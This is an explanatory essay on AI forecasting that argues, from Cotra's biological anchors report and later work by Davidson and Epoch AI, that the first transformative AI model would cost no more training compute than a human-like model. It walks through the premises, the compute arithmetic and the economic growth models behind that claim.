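# How hard is it to train the first transformative AI model, compared with a human-like model?

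## Training cost, transformative models and human-like models

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One way to forecast its arrival is to estimate how much computation it would take to train, and then when somebody could pay for that much. Ajeya Cotra did this in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written for Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funds work on the risks of AI. Many later forecasters have built on her numbers or disputed them.

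Part of the case is that the first transformative AI model should cost no more to train than a human-like one. A model that could do a human worker's job would be enough to transform the economy, and something cheaper might be enough too. If that is right, an estimate of the cost of training a human-like model gives an upper bound for the transformative one. Several of these words, starting with "cost", have narrower meanings here than in ordinary talk about AI.

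### What it costs to train a model

Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary of Cotra's work for lay readers, contrasts two ways of getting a computer to do a task. A programmer can write out every step, which works well for tasks like searching a database. For other tasks, such as telling a photo of a dog from a photo of a cat, nobody knows how to write the steps down, so developers train a neural network instead. The network's adjustable numbers, called parameters, start at random values. The developers run a million labelled photos through the network, and after each photo a procedure adjusts the parameters slightly towards the right answer. Training takes a great many examples, and each one requires computation that costs money.

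The unit of that arithmetic is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. It measures the speed of a chip or a running model, while FLOP measures the total computation used in a training run.

OpenAI trained GPT-3, the 175-billion-parameter language model it released in 2020, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic as that. Training therefore took about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in total.

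GPT-3 took on the order of 10^23 FLOP to train. PaLM, a Google model from 2022, took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected that ten notable models would pass 10^26 FLOP, more than 300 times GPT-3's total, by 2026. These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about a transformative model, for which Cotra's estimates span about 22 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). With a range that wide, the exponent matters much more than whether GPT-3 took one or three times 10^23 FLOP.

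In this debate, "training compute" means only the FLOP used in the final training run. It excludes the research leading up to that run, failed runs and salaries. Cotra guessed that in 2020 a whole project cost 10 to 100 times as much as its final run, and she expected the ratio to fall as runs became more expensive.

The cost of training a model depends on its size and its task. A bigger network does more arithmetic every time it runs. The task matters because, as Karnofsky points out, a million tries at something that takes an hour require far more computation than a million tries at something that takes a second. Cotra uses "effective horizon length" to mean how long a model must act, in time at human speed, before it gets one useful piece of feedback. A language model gets feedback immediately after guessing each word. In her interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety,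 Cotra gave examples of longer horizons: a ten-minute game of StarCraft that ends in a win or a loss, an hour on a textbook problem before looking up the answer, and, at the longest, an animal that lives for years before it either reproduces or doesn't. The horizon is measured at human speed because a computer can run a model much faster than a person thinks. For a language model, one second at human speed is the time it takes to process three or four words, about what a person reads in a second.

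Cotra called the effective horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty, and in 2020 she found everything from one second to several years plausible.

### Three kinds of model that are easy to confuse

Cotra told Filan that transformative AI means software with as much impact on the world as the industrial or agricultural revolution. Her working test is that economic growth becomes ten times faster. The world economy would then double every two and a half years instead of about every 25, and annual growth would rise from a little under 3% to about 32%.

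This definition leaves out the software's internal structure. Cotra regards that as an advantage, because Open Philanthropy cared about the effects and wanted to avoid arguments over whether a machine can love, or whether the AI will be one program or thousands. Filan suggested that the definition might be too abstract to work with, and Cotra agreed that this was a drawback. It is a serious drawback for a cost estimate, because nobody can estimate the cost of training a model that is defined only by its effects.

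So she estimated the training cost of something narrower, a transformative model, which is a single trained model that would bring about transformative AI if many copies of it were used. She pictured something like GPT-3, but general enough and widely enough used to bring about that change. The model she had in mind would double the economy within a couple of years if it were released into the world as it was when she was speaking. The date matters because a model that would have transformed the economy of 2020 might add much less to a world that already had others nearly as good.

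A human-like model, which Cotra calls a "virtual human", is one that can do what a human remote worker does, about as well, as fast and as cheaply. A system that matched a good accountant would not count if it took a month to do a day's work or cost ten thousand dollars an hour to run. The definition covers only remote work, so it excludes plumbing, nursing and anything else that needs a body. Cotra used this model as a reference point. She judged it sufficient for a transformation, and probably a bit more than necessary, but she did not expect anybody to build exactly this because it is such a specific target.

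Neither of these is quite what people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), though the difference is hard to state exactly because AGI has no settled definition. Cotra describes it as a program that can do everything a human can do, as well as a human can. A later Open Philanthropy report, which extends her framework to how fast AI will improve, defines it as AI that could readily perform about 100% of cognitive tasks. Epoch AI's *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI* argues that such definitions are vague because they don't specify whether the system has to beat every human, the top tenth or the median one.

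The human-like model avoids some of that vagueness by fixing a job, a speed and a price. It need not outdo the best specialist in every field. A transformative model can fall further short of AGI. Cotra expected one to share many human abilities, be superhuman at some things people do badly, have gaps elsewhere, and perhaps be somewhat less capable than a person overall. AGI could also exist without transforming the economy much. A program that could do every cognitive task, but cost much more to run than the wages of the people it might replace, would meet the usual definitions of AGI and leave most of the economy unchanged.

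### Why one model stands in for all of transformative AI

Cotra used a single transformative model as a proxy because it was concrete enough to yield a median estimate, not because she claimed that the transformation would come from one enormous training run. She told Filan that the proxy could mislead in either direction. Transformative AI might come earlier than a single transformative model if developers could achieve the same effect by combining several specialised models with some hand-written programming. It might come later if computation was not the bottleneck, since a laboratory could afford the run but lack the data, or the simulated environments in which the model would practise. She thought the resulting error was considerable, but smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate itself.

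In its 2022 summary of the report, Epoch AI leans towards the first of these possibilities. Training one giant model is an unusually brute-force way to build AI, so the date when it becomes possible could serve as a "soft upper bound" on the date of transformative AI. The bound is soft because it holds only if people find methods that need less computation, and if nothing other than computation delays the giant model.

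Computation was also a practical basis for the forecast because it can be measured in units, unlike ideas and data quality. Epoch AI notes that researchers had proposed many of the methods behind modern AI decades before there was enough computing power for them to give competitive results. This is decent evidence that computation has been a bottleneck, but weaker evidence that it will be the last one.

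### Requirement and affordability

Forecasting when a single transformative model could be trained means estimating how much training compute it would need, given the methods of a particular year, and in what year some developer could afford that much.

Cotra stated her requirement for 2020 methods, although nobody in 2020 could have tried such a training run. The later Open Philanthropy report explains what a requirement "given the methods of a particular year" means. For 2020, it is the amount of compute with which that year's experts would succeed if they were given the compute and two to five years to experiment with it and design the run. The requirement therefore allows for some engineering but excludes any discovery that would have taken longer.

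According to Epoch AI's summary, Cotra's report assumes that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, and that better methods halve the compute needed every two to three years. It also assumes that spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a cap of 1% of the GDP of the largest country. Over ten years, if methods halve the compute needed every two and a half years, price and methods each contribute a factor of 16 and spending a factor of 32. Together they increase the effective compute of the largest run by a factor of about 8,000, or nearly four orders of magnitude. Combining these trends with her estimates of the compute required, Cotra got a median of 2052 for an affordable transformative model, which she rounded to 2050 for transformative AI.

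The comparison between a transformative model and a human-like one covers only how many FLOP each takes to train. If chips turn out to be more expensive than Cotra assumed, that would delay the date when somebody can afford to train the model without changing the number of FLOP it needs.

Improvements in methods are harder to account for, because they change how much compute is required. Epoch AI defines algorithmic progress as improvement in algorithms and architectures that reduces the compute needed to reach a given level of performance. To compare runs from different years, forecasters often use effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by the gain from algorithmic progress since a reference year. If methods have become ten times more efficient since 2020, a run of 10^25 FLOP today has an effective compute of 10^26 FLOP relative to 2020. Any comparison between two models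 also has to assume methods from the same year. A human-like model built with 2020 methods might well need more compute than a transformative model built with 2030 methods, but that difference would only show that methods had improved.

### Where the question came from

People were forecasting AGI from the size of the brain before Cotra's report. She told Filan that Marvin Minsky and Ray Kurzweil argued this way in the 1990s. The roboticist Hans Moravec made the same kind of argument. They estimated how much computation the human brain performs and how fast the price of computation was falling, and expected AGI at about the time when a machine as powerful as the brain would cost, say, $1,000 or $10,000. By Cotra's account, these forecasts tended to fall between 2010 and 2030.

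She thought they had left out the computation needed to find the program. A computer fast enough to run a mind is no use without a mind to run, and with present methods the way to get one is to train it. Training takes far more computation than running the result. Her central estimate for the brain is about 10^15 FLOP/s, and a machine working at that speed would need some 300 million years to perform 10^31 FLOP, the low end of her main estimates for training.

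This also changed the spread of AGI dates that seemed reasonable. Cotra had noticed that people tended to think either that brain-sized hardware was already cheap and AGI could come any day, or that deep learning would never get there and AGI was perhaps 70 years off. If the search for AGI takes far more compute than running one brain, but not a hopeless amount, AGI could also plausibly arrive in the decades between.

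Open Philanthropy wanted the estimate to check a 2016 forecast by Karnofsky, who had put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Whether that forecast held up affected how much money should go to AI risk rather than to other causes. The report grew out of conversations with two technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, but Cotra said that the conclusions were her own and did not necessarily represent their views. She posted the unfinished report on the forum LessWrong in September 2020. In the accompanying note, *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the numbers were very much in flux and asked readers not to circulate the headline graphs.

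To estimate how much computation the search would take, Cotra again used biological quantities, which she called biological anchors, such as the computation a brain performs while a child grows up or the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. Different anchors lead to very different estimates. By the time she spoke to Filan, most of the criticism she had received was about which anchor to believe, and very little was about the numbers within any one of them.

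## The argument that the first transformative model costs no more than a human-like one

Biological anchors are estimates about brains, so they can directly give at most the cost of training a model that works about as well as a brain. Extending that estimate to a transformative model relies on Cotra's judgement, in her interview with Filan, that a human-like model is "sufficient if not quite necessary" for a transformation.

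Written out in full, the argument has three premises:

1. A human-like model would be transformative.
2. Developers could train a human-like model at cost C.
3. The first transformative model that anybody builds will be the cheapest one available.

Conclusion: the first transformative model will cost at most C to train.

People often reason this way. Someone who has to be in Edinburgh tonight and knows of a £90 train can be sure that the cheapest way there costs no more than £90, without looking up coaches or flights. Her plans can still go wrong if the train stops short of Edinburgh, the ticket turns out to cost £140, or she takes a taxi without checking the trains. Each of these corresponds to the failure of one premise.

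### The formula, and what it leaves open

Let T be the set of all transformative models, and let C(m) be the training compute of a model m, using the methods of some fixed year. Call the human-like model h. Premise 1 amounts to the claim that h belongs to T. It follows that

min{C(m) : m ∈ T} ≤ C(h)

By definition, the minimum cost is no greater than any other cost in the set, so it is at most C(h). C(h) is at most C by premise 2. The first model that somebody builds has the minimum cost by premise 3, so it costs at most C(h), and therefore at most C.

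The inequality follows trivially from the three premises. It holds even if nobody builds h or wants to, and we don't need to know what else is in T, which might have one member or thousands. Discovering a new member of T, or widening T to include combinations of specialised models, can lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, but can't raise it.

This argument answers a common objection to Cotra's estimate, that AI won't develop in the way she models. Karnofsky agrees that it won't. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he writes that the report "acts as if" transformative AI will come from brute trial and error on very long tasks, which it almost certainly won't. He expects narrow systems to prove useful first and to attract money, attention and data. They would then gradually become broader until some combination of them could automate enough of science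 and technology, without any single "master run". He still finds the estimate useful as an upper bound. If transformative AI could be built the way Cotra models, the difficulty of doing so limits how hard it is to build, even if developers end up using another method.

Cotra had made the same point in her report, in a passage quoted in Karnofsky's *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*. She argued that, by the time one route to transformative AI is affordable, somebody may plausibly develop it through "that route or any cheaper route". She applied this both to an economy transformed by many different technologies and to a future kind of AI unrelated to modern machine learning.

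If no amount of computation would produce a human-like model with a given year's methods, then C(h) is infinite. The inequality still holds, but it puts no useful limit on the computation needed for the first transformative model. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI and the "Eliezer" of Karnofsky's title, objected to the estimate on roughly these grounds. He suspected that a scaled-up version of GPT-3's architecture would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. Karnofsky replied that something fairly close to that architecture was a strong contender, and that a slightly modified version of the assumption seemed to him "tentative and probably true". They disagreed about premise 2, but neither disputed the inequality.

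The other premises are also open to doubt. Premise 1 fails if an economy full of human-like models would still grow slowly, perhaps because it was short of something remote workers can't supply. Premise 3 fails if developers overlook the cheapest route or have reasons to avoid it.

Premise 3 is also stronger than the conclusion requires, because the first transformative model doesn't have to be the cheapest possible one, as long as it costs no more than h. If the cheapest costs a thousandth as much as h, developers could choose a model a hundred times more expensive than necessary and still spend less than h would cost. If h is itself the cheapest, any more expensive choice would make the conclusion false. The gap between the lowest possible cost and the cost of h therefore matters even to someone who only wants an upper bound.

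If someone gives each of the three premises a 90% chance of being true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 30%. The conclusion then has at least a 70% chance of being true, or at least about 73% if the premises are independent. Its probability could be higher, because it can be true even if a premise is false. For example, a human-like model might fail to transform the economy while some cheaper system succeeds.

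### The version in time

Forecasters mostly want a date, and the argument carries over to dates without much trouble. Let B(t) be the largest number of FLOP that any developer can afford for one training run in year t, and let C_m(t) be the training compute that model m needs with the methods of that year. The first transformative model becomes affordable in the first year when

B(t) ≥ min{C_m(t) : m ∈ T}

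The minimum is never more than C_h(t), so the first transformative model becomes affordable no later than the year in which the human-like model does. The budget B(t) rises as chips get cheaper and developers spend more, while the requirements C_m(t) fall as methods improve. The requirements may fall at different rates, and the cheapest route may change over time, but the argument still holds because the minimum is at most C_h(t) in every year.

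A transformative model that needs less compute than a human-like one could arrive earlier, but the faster the effective compute of the largest affordable training run grows, the smaller the difference in time. At the growth rates Cotra assumed, effective compute grows by roughly 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, so each order of magnitude between the human-like model and the least compute-intensive transformative one brings the date forward by about two and a half years. For example, if the largest affordable run is four orders of magnitude too small for a human-like model, that model is about ten years away, and a transformative model that needs a tenth as much compute is between seven and eight years away.

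A model may not be built in the year it becomes affordable. Cotra expected her model to give too high a probability of transformative AI for early dates such as 2025. Even if a developer could pay for the computation by then, there would be little time to assemble datasets, test the system and satisfy regulators. For a date like 2075, she expected the probability to be too low, because researchers would probably have found an entirely different path by then. The upper limit on the date is therefore least reliable for the years closest to the forecast.

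### How far below the ceiling the cheapest route may lie

The inequality still holds if the minimum equals C(h). Whether the minimum is likely to be much lower depends on how many other routes there are and how widely their costs vary.

More than one kind of model might be transformative, and Cotra describes two. One could take over a wide range of jobs, as a fairly close substitute for an arbitrary worker. The other, a sort of automated scientist and engineer, would speed up research so much that some further technology, such as the emulation of whole brains on computers, arrived within a couple of years and raised the growth rate. Developers might be able to train either model in several ways.

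A made-up example gives some idea of the sizes involved. Suppose there are n routes, one of which is the human-like model, and nobody knows what any of them costs. Take the base-10 logarithm of each cost, so that one unit is one order of magnitude. Let each of these log costs follow a normal distribution with the same mean μ and a standard deviation of 2, and let them be independent. The expected log cost of the cheapest route is then

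μ − 2 × e(n)

where e(n) is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 0.56 for two draws, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. The table gives the resulting gaps between the mean and the expected minimum, along with the gaps when the log costs have a correlation of 0.75.

| Number of routes | Gap if costs are independent (orders of magnitude) | Gap if the correlation is 0.75 (orders of magnitude) |
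|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

More routes mean more chances that one of them is unexpectedly cheap, even though no single route becomes cheaper. With five independent routes, there is an 80% chance that something other than the human-like model is the cheapest, and a 58% chance that at least one route costs less than a hundredth of the typical figure. The gain from each additional route shrinks. Going from two routes to five lowers the expected minimum cost by 1.2 orders of magnitude, and adding another five lowers it by a further 0.75.

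Correlation halves the gaps between the average route and the cheapest because the routes then share part of their uncertainty. Each log cost has a variance of 4. With a correlation of 0.75, a component shared by all the routes contributes 3 of that variance, and a component specific to each route contributes 1. The shared component raises or lowers all the log costs together, so it does not affect the gaps. They depend only on the specific component, which has a standard deviation of 1 instead of 2.

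The figure of 0.75 is only an illustration, but there are good reasons to expect a high correlation. Cotra told Filan that all her anchors depend on her estimate of the brain's computation, so an error in that estimate would shift them all. She also thinks that either of her two kinds of transformative model would probably have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does, because nobody could include every job or every scientific problem in the training data. If efficient learning accounts for most of the cost, the two routes share most of their cost, and having both helps much less than the independent case suggests.

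The assumption of equal means is generous too. If two independent routes have central estimates of 10^33 and 10^37 FLOP, each uncertain by two orders of magnitude, the expected log compute of whichever route needs less is 32.9. That is only a tenth of an order of magnitude below the first route alone. A route that looks ten thousand times more demanding will occasionally turn out to need less compute, but not often enough to lower the expected value much.

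This calculation is easily confused with combining two estimates of a single quantity. If 10^33 and 10^37 were such estimates, made by different methods, somebody who trusted both equally should average them on the log scale. That gives 10^35, about a hundred times more than the expected minimum of two routes. Taking the minimum would be a mistake in that case, because both estimates would describe the same quantity. The question of how to combine estimates came up early in the report's history. According to *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, a forum post about David Roodman's April 2020 review of a draft, his main criticism was of the report's "ecumenical" approach. The discussion there includes the standard Bayesian rule for two normal distributions that describe the same quantity: their combination has a mean between the two, closer to the more precise one.

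Cotra's six anchors are rival estimates of this sort. She asked how likely each anchor was to represent the minimum computation that would be enough with 2020 methods, so she has already allowed for routes that need less computation. Taking the lowest of the six medians would count those routes twice. It would give about 10^28 FLOP, the median for an anchor to which she gave a probability of only 5%.

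The idea of a ceiling does appear in how she added up her probabilities. She gave about an 80% chance that either the most demanding of her brain-sized estimates, with a median of 10^38 FLOP, or one that needs less compute would work. She gave about a 90% chance that either the anchor based on the whole of evolution, with a median a thousand times higher at 10^41 FLOP, or one that needs less would work.

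### Cheaper than a human-like model, cheaper than the brain

The conclusion that the first transformative model is no harder to train than a human-like model is often confused with the claims that it is no harder than the brain and that it is easier than both. Cotra's own numbers show how one of these claims can be true while another is false.

She told Filan that she made two adjustments to get from the brain to a transformative model. A transformative model could be somewhat less powerful and less general than a person, which might make it one order of magnitude smaller. But things that people design tend to be worse than their natural counterparts, as cameras are worse than eyes, and she estimated that this would make a model built with 2020 methods a couple of orders of magnitude larger. Her median transformative model was therefore ten times the size of the brain, where size means the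 computation needed to run it at human speed. If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, the model needs 10^16 FLOP/s. A model that had to match the brain in full would get only the second adjustment, and would need about 10^17 FLOP/s.

On these figures, the transformative model is smaller than the human-like one but larger than the brain. The difference in training compute is greater than the difference in size, because bigger models also need more data. Cotra estimates that a model ten times bigger takes about a hundred times more compute to train. If the transformative model were ten times smaller than the human-like one, it would therefore need about a hundredth of the training compute, even without counting alternative routes.

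"No harder than the brain" is also ambiguous when applied to training, because the brain's training could mean either one person's growing up or the evolution of nervous systems. Cotra puts the first at about 10^24 FLOP and the second at about 10^41. Her three estimates for training a brain-sized transformative model run from 10^31 to 10^38 FLOP, which is at least ten million times more than growing up takes and at least a thousand times less than evolution took.

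The claim that a transformative model is easier than both the brain and a human-like model needs still more support. For it to run on less computation than the brain, its more modest task would have to save more than the two orders of magnitude that poor design adds, and Cotra allowed a saving of only one. Someone might believe the saving is larger, or expect the design penalty to shrink as methods improve, but neither belief follows from the three premises. Confusing the claims can also lead people to reject one that may still hold. A critic who showed that artificial networks were a thousand times less efficient than brains would have refuted the claim that a transformative model is no harder than the brain. The human-like model would then be harder to train, which would raise the ceiling on the transformative model's difficulty, but the first transformative model could still be no harder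 to train than the human-like one.

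## Whether a human-like model is enough, and whether less would do

Premise 1 is that a human-like model would be transformative. By Cotra's definition, a transformative model has to double the economy within a couple of years and keep growth accelerating after that. No single remote worker could do that, however good, so the premise depends on what happens when people run very many copies of the model.

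### From one model to faster growth

An employer who needs another accountant has to find a person who spent about twenty years growing up and studying. Once a human-like model exists, the employer can rent a copy. The copy can work nights and weekends, about four times the hours of a full-time employee, and developers can transfer what one copy learns to the others.

The number of copies that can run depends on the supply of chips, and the size of the training run gives a rough idea of how many chips somebody must already have. On Cotra's figures, a human-like model takes about 10^17 FLOP/s to run and, at the bottom of her range, about 10^33 FLOP to train. To finish training in a year, the chips must together do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s. The same chips could then run about 300 million copies. If each copy worked four times as many hours as a person, they would do the work of more than a billion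 people, compared with a world labour force of about 3.6 billion. If training took a thousand times more compute over the same year, the chips could run a thousand times as many copies.

This reasoning assumes that enough chips to run many copies of a human-like model will exist before the model does. If the model had existed at the start of 2025, the world could have run only about 3,000 copies of it. Epoch AI estimated for *GATE* (2025), its model of how AI automation affects growth, that about 10^28 FLOP a year was then available for running AI systems.

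The economic stakes are large because about half of the world's roughly $100 trillion annual output goes to human labour, according to Davidson (2023) in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, the Open Philanthropy report that extends Cotra's framework. But a one-off increase in labour would raise output only once. For growth to stay high, the extra output has to lead to still more labour or better technology. Karnofsky describes such a loop in *The Duplicator*, a Cold Takes blog post about a machine that makes instant copies of people. More people have more ideas, the ideas raise output, and for most of history the extra output fed more people. This loop ended when richer families stopped having more children. Human-like models would restore it, since a richer world could buy more chips and run more copies.

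### A model that costs $10,000 an hour

At this price, a model with all the abilities of a remote worker does not count as human-like. One copy working 2,000 hours a year would cost $20 million, and a million copies would cost $20 trillion, nearly a fifth of world output. A company might pay this price for help with a drug or a chip design, but not for bookkeeping.

Such a price is plausible. In Part 1 of the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson calculates that a computer as powerful as the brain costs about $10 an hour, because it needs ten chips that each do 10^14 FLOP/s and rent for about a dollar an hour. He therefore expects AI to undercut people as soon as it can do their work, though he allows that the first system to manage a task may be very expensive to run. If designed networks need a hundred times as much computation as brains, as Cotra guessed for 2020 methods, the same calculation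 gives $1,000 an hour.

The price would probably fall quickly. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* that the compute cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a workload that costs $10,000 now would cost about $10 in five years. The prices customers pay for a given benchmark score have fallen faster since 2023, by a factor of 5 to 13 a year, but part of that drop comes from competition between suppliers.

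Developers can also use less compute to train a model if they use more to run it. In *GATE*, a model with a tenth of the training compute that a task normally requires can still do the task if it uses a hundred times as much compute to run. By default, this trade stops at about 300 times less training compute and 100,000 times more compute to run. So a laboratory might train a model with a worker's abilities using less compute than the ceiling, then wait years until the model was cheap enough for most employers to run. The wait would delay transformative AI without increasing the compute needed for training.

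### A model that cannot do physical work

This describes every human-like model, because the definition covers only remote work. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* used GPT-4o to sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations. GPT-4o classed 34% of the tasks as ones people can do remotely. The five most important tasks were all remote in only 13% of occupations.

How much output would rise depends on how well remote work can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, the two kinds of work need each other, and a glut of one soon stops helping. If σ is above 1, more of one can largely make up for a shortage of the other. The researcher used a standard production function:

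Y = [αR^ρ + (1 − α)N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

Here Y is output, R is remote labour and N is all other labour, each measured relative to today's level, and α is the remote share, 0.34. The pessimistic case has σ = 0.5, so ρ = −1. As R grows without limit, the first term vanishes and Y approaches N/0.66, about 1.5 times today's output. The researcher also assumes that half of the displaced remote workers move to other jobs, which raises N by about a quarter and brings output to 1.9 times today's level. In the optimistic case, with σ = 10, output rises more than tenfold once there is at least a hundred times as much remote labour.

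A doubling over a decade is about 7% growth a year, and a tenfold rise is about 26%. Cotra's threshold is about 32% a year, so even a tenfold rise falls a little short. But the calculation leaves out everything that millions of extra researchers might invent.

The researcher thinks the optimistic case is more likely, partly because US output fell by only about 9% between late 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, although the pandemic had moved roughly a third of workers to working from home. This is weak evidence about σ, because it may only show that many people could already do their jobs from home, in which case the remote share is higher than 34%. Epoch AI acknowledges this reading and replies that automation would have a very large effect either way. The effect would be large, but it could be well short of tenfold, since the same formula gives a factor of about 4.4 with a remote share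 of 60% and σ still at 0.5. Separate evidence on how well skilled labour replaces unskilled labour suggests a σ of perhaps 4, if skilled and unskilled work are a good stand-in for remote and non-remote work.

### Slow adoption

A tenfold rise in output meets Cotra's test if it takes about eight years or less. Over thirty years, the same rise would mean growth of 8% a year, which would be extraordinary by historical standards but not transformative in her sense. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson distinguishes how fast AI becomes capable from how fast it affects the world. If regulation or safety concerns kept capable systems out of the economy, and those barriers came down over decades, AI would change the world slowly even if its capabilities improved rapidly.

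This worry has some historical support, since a country can have a technology for decades and barely use it. In a 2023 essay collecting the arguments against explosive growth, Ramani and Wang, a journalist and an AI researcher, cite economists who found that differences in how intensively countries used new technologies explain much of the difference in their incomes in the twentieth century.

Unlike most earlier technology, a human-like model can do a whole job, taking over the email account and deadlines of the person who left. A system that does a third of somebody's job forces the employer to redesign the job, and the research that Davidson cites found that firms usually have to do this before machine learning pays off. A human-like model should therefore be quicker to adopt than the partial systems that come before it, at least where no licensing board or union has a say.

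### The objection from bottlenecks

Even instant adoption would not remove the bottlenecks. Ramani and Wang imagine an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster but doesn't speed up construction, the economy may only double, because opinion pieces can't substitute for buildings. In the production function above, with half the economy in each sector and σ = 0.5, output rises by a factor of 1.98. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in the 1960s, and Ramani and Wang think it helps explain why trend growth in output per person in the leading economies has never exceeded 3% a year, despite electricity, computers and the internet.

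The usual reply is that research is different, because its results can remove bottlenecks elsewhere. If builders are scarce, a million extra engineers can work on robots that build. Davidson guesses that if unlimited AI did all cognitive work, but there was no extra equipment, world output would rise only about sixfold. But he guesses that under the same conditions, progress in computer hardware research would speed up about a hundredfold. He calls these guesses wild, and in his Part 1 he gives a fourfold rise in output instead.

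The difference between a fourfold and a sixfold jump in output matters because some output is invested in new equipment. The default settings of *GATE* include about $450 trillion of capital and $110 trillion of yearly output. At today's saving rate of about 27%, investment does little more than replace what wears out. If output quadrupled while the capital stayed the same, that saving rate would increase the capital stock by about 20% a year, compared with about 33% after a sixfold jump. When labour is unlimited and capital is scarce, output grows roughly as fast as capital. Growth under the sixfold guess would therefore just pass Cotra's test without any new technology, while the fourfold guess would also require research or higher saving. Neither calculation accounts for limits on land and energy, or for jobs that still need people.

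But research has its own bottlenecks. In an example from Ramani and Wang, AI summarises scientific papers, but the next paper still has to wait for somebody to pipette fluids into test tubes. They quote the economist Matt Clancy, who compares invention to a class project that nobody may leave until every student has finished. Clancy concludes that if some steps stay manual, there is no acceleration at all.

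That conclusion seems too strong for the decade or so after a human-like model appears. If AI takes over half the steps, the scientists who used to do them can move to the other half and get through it twice as fast. Clancy's argument implies that this gain happens only once, but it could be large. Automating a share x of the steps and moving people to the rest multiplies output by 1/(1 − x), so a tenfold speed-up requires AI to do 90% of the steps. In Davidson's version, very abundant AI labour on the automated steps can raise the multiple to as much as 1/(1 − x)^3, and then automating 54% is enough. A human-like model could do all the desk work in research, which is nearly all the work in mathematics or software but may be well under 90% of it in biology.

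Premise 1 looks likely but not certain. It would fail if remote and physical work are poor substitutes for each other and research cannot quickly make up for the shortage of physical labor. It would also fail if governments or employers held back use of the copies for decades.

### Lesser targets

Cotra thought a human-like model was not much more capable than a model would need to be to transform the world. She told Filan that a model much less capable than a person on many dimensions would not have been transformative in the world as it was then. But a model can fall short of a human worker in less important ways.

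Karnofsky focuses on what he calls PASTA (process for automating scientific and technological advancement), which is AI that can do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. It wouldn't have to do other jobs, such as selling houses or settling insurance claims. If the argument about research is right, PASTA would be enough, because people could use its discoveries to transform the rest of the economy.

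PASTA is narrower than a human-like model, but training it may not take much less compute. A model that has to do a set of tasks needs enough training for the hardest one, so dropping tasks saves compute only if the hardest task is among those dropped. PASTA still has to do science, which includes some of the hardest tasks. An experiment can take months to show whether an idea was good, and according to Cotra, such slow feedback increases the compute needed for training.

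Automated AI research is more likely to need less training than a human-like model. The work happens on computers, many experiments finish within hours, and a program can often score the result. Davidson assumes slightly lower training requirements for automating AI research than for automating the general economy. In his model, AI that can do 20% of the economy's tasks might already do 40% of the tasks in AI research, and it would then help to build its successors. In his best-guess scenario, the step from 20% to 100% of the economy's tasks takes about 12 years without this automation and about five with it. An automated AI researcher would be transformative mainly through the models it helped to create, and a shortage of chips for experiments could slow its work.

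A set of specialised models might also be enough, and Davidson says his framework fits many narrow systems working together better than it fits one general system. The compute required is then the total across all the training runs. Ten models at 10^32 FLOP each would take 10^33 FLOP, a thousandth of his requirement for a system that can do everything. They would probably be weakest at work that falls between specialities, such as noticing that a client's tax question is really about divorce.

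### How much compute the easier tasks need

Davidson and Epoch AI both estimate the training requirements for AI that can do only some tasks by ranking tasks from easiest to hardest and assigning each a requirement. Davidson's best guess is that AI needs 10^36 effective FLOP, measured against 2020 methods, to do all cognitive tasks, but only 10^32 to do 20% of them, weighted by what people earned for them in 2020. This gap is four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible.

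The evidence for that gap is thin. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times the size of its predecessor's, and Davidson guesses that it might take two more improvements of that size to get from 20% of tasks to all of them, which suggests a gap of about five orders of magnitude. Extrapolating from the relation between brain size and IQ suggests about two. If the easy tasks need only seconds of work per piece of feedback in training and the hard ones need months, the gap is more than five orders of magnitude.

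*GATE* assumes by default that automating all tasks requires 10^36.5 effective FLOP, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41. The simulation starts with 10% of tasks automated, and no more are automated until about 10^30.5 effective FLOP. The automated share then rises by 15 percentage points with every order of magnitude. The table combines these defaults with the gains in output from Davidson's simplest calculation, which ignores capital. The lower gains assume only that people move to the remaining tasks, while the higher gains assume practically unlimited AI labour on the automated tasks.

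| Share of tasks automated | Training compute (effective FLOP) | Rise in output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10^31.2 | 1.25 to 2 times |
| 50% | 10^33.2 | 2 to 8 times |
| 75% | 10^34.8 | 4 to 64 times |

Davidson thinks AI that can do half of all cognitive tasks may already have a roughly transformative effect. By the table's figures, such AI needs about a two-thousandth of the compute needed for all tasks. If he is right, the ceiling is more than three orders of magnitude above what a transformation requires.

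These requirements are assumptions, and the two sets are not independent. Davidson uses Cotra's distribution for the training requirements of AI that can do everything, and Epoch AI takes its central figure from her report, so agreement between them is not evidence for her estimate. Epoch AI's default also leaves out five years of algorithmic progress, because it counts progress only from 2025, while Cotra stated her requirement for 2020 methods.

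Putting the tasks in a single order also hides how uneven AI systems' abilities are. A system can be far better than people in one field but unable to finish an ordinary day's work in another, and by 2026 there was some evidence of this.

### Capability and economic effect in 2026

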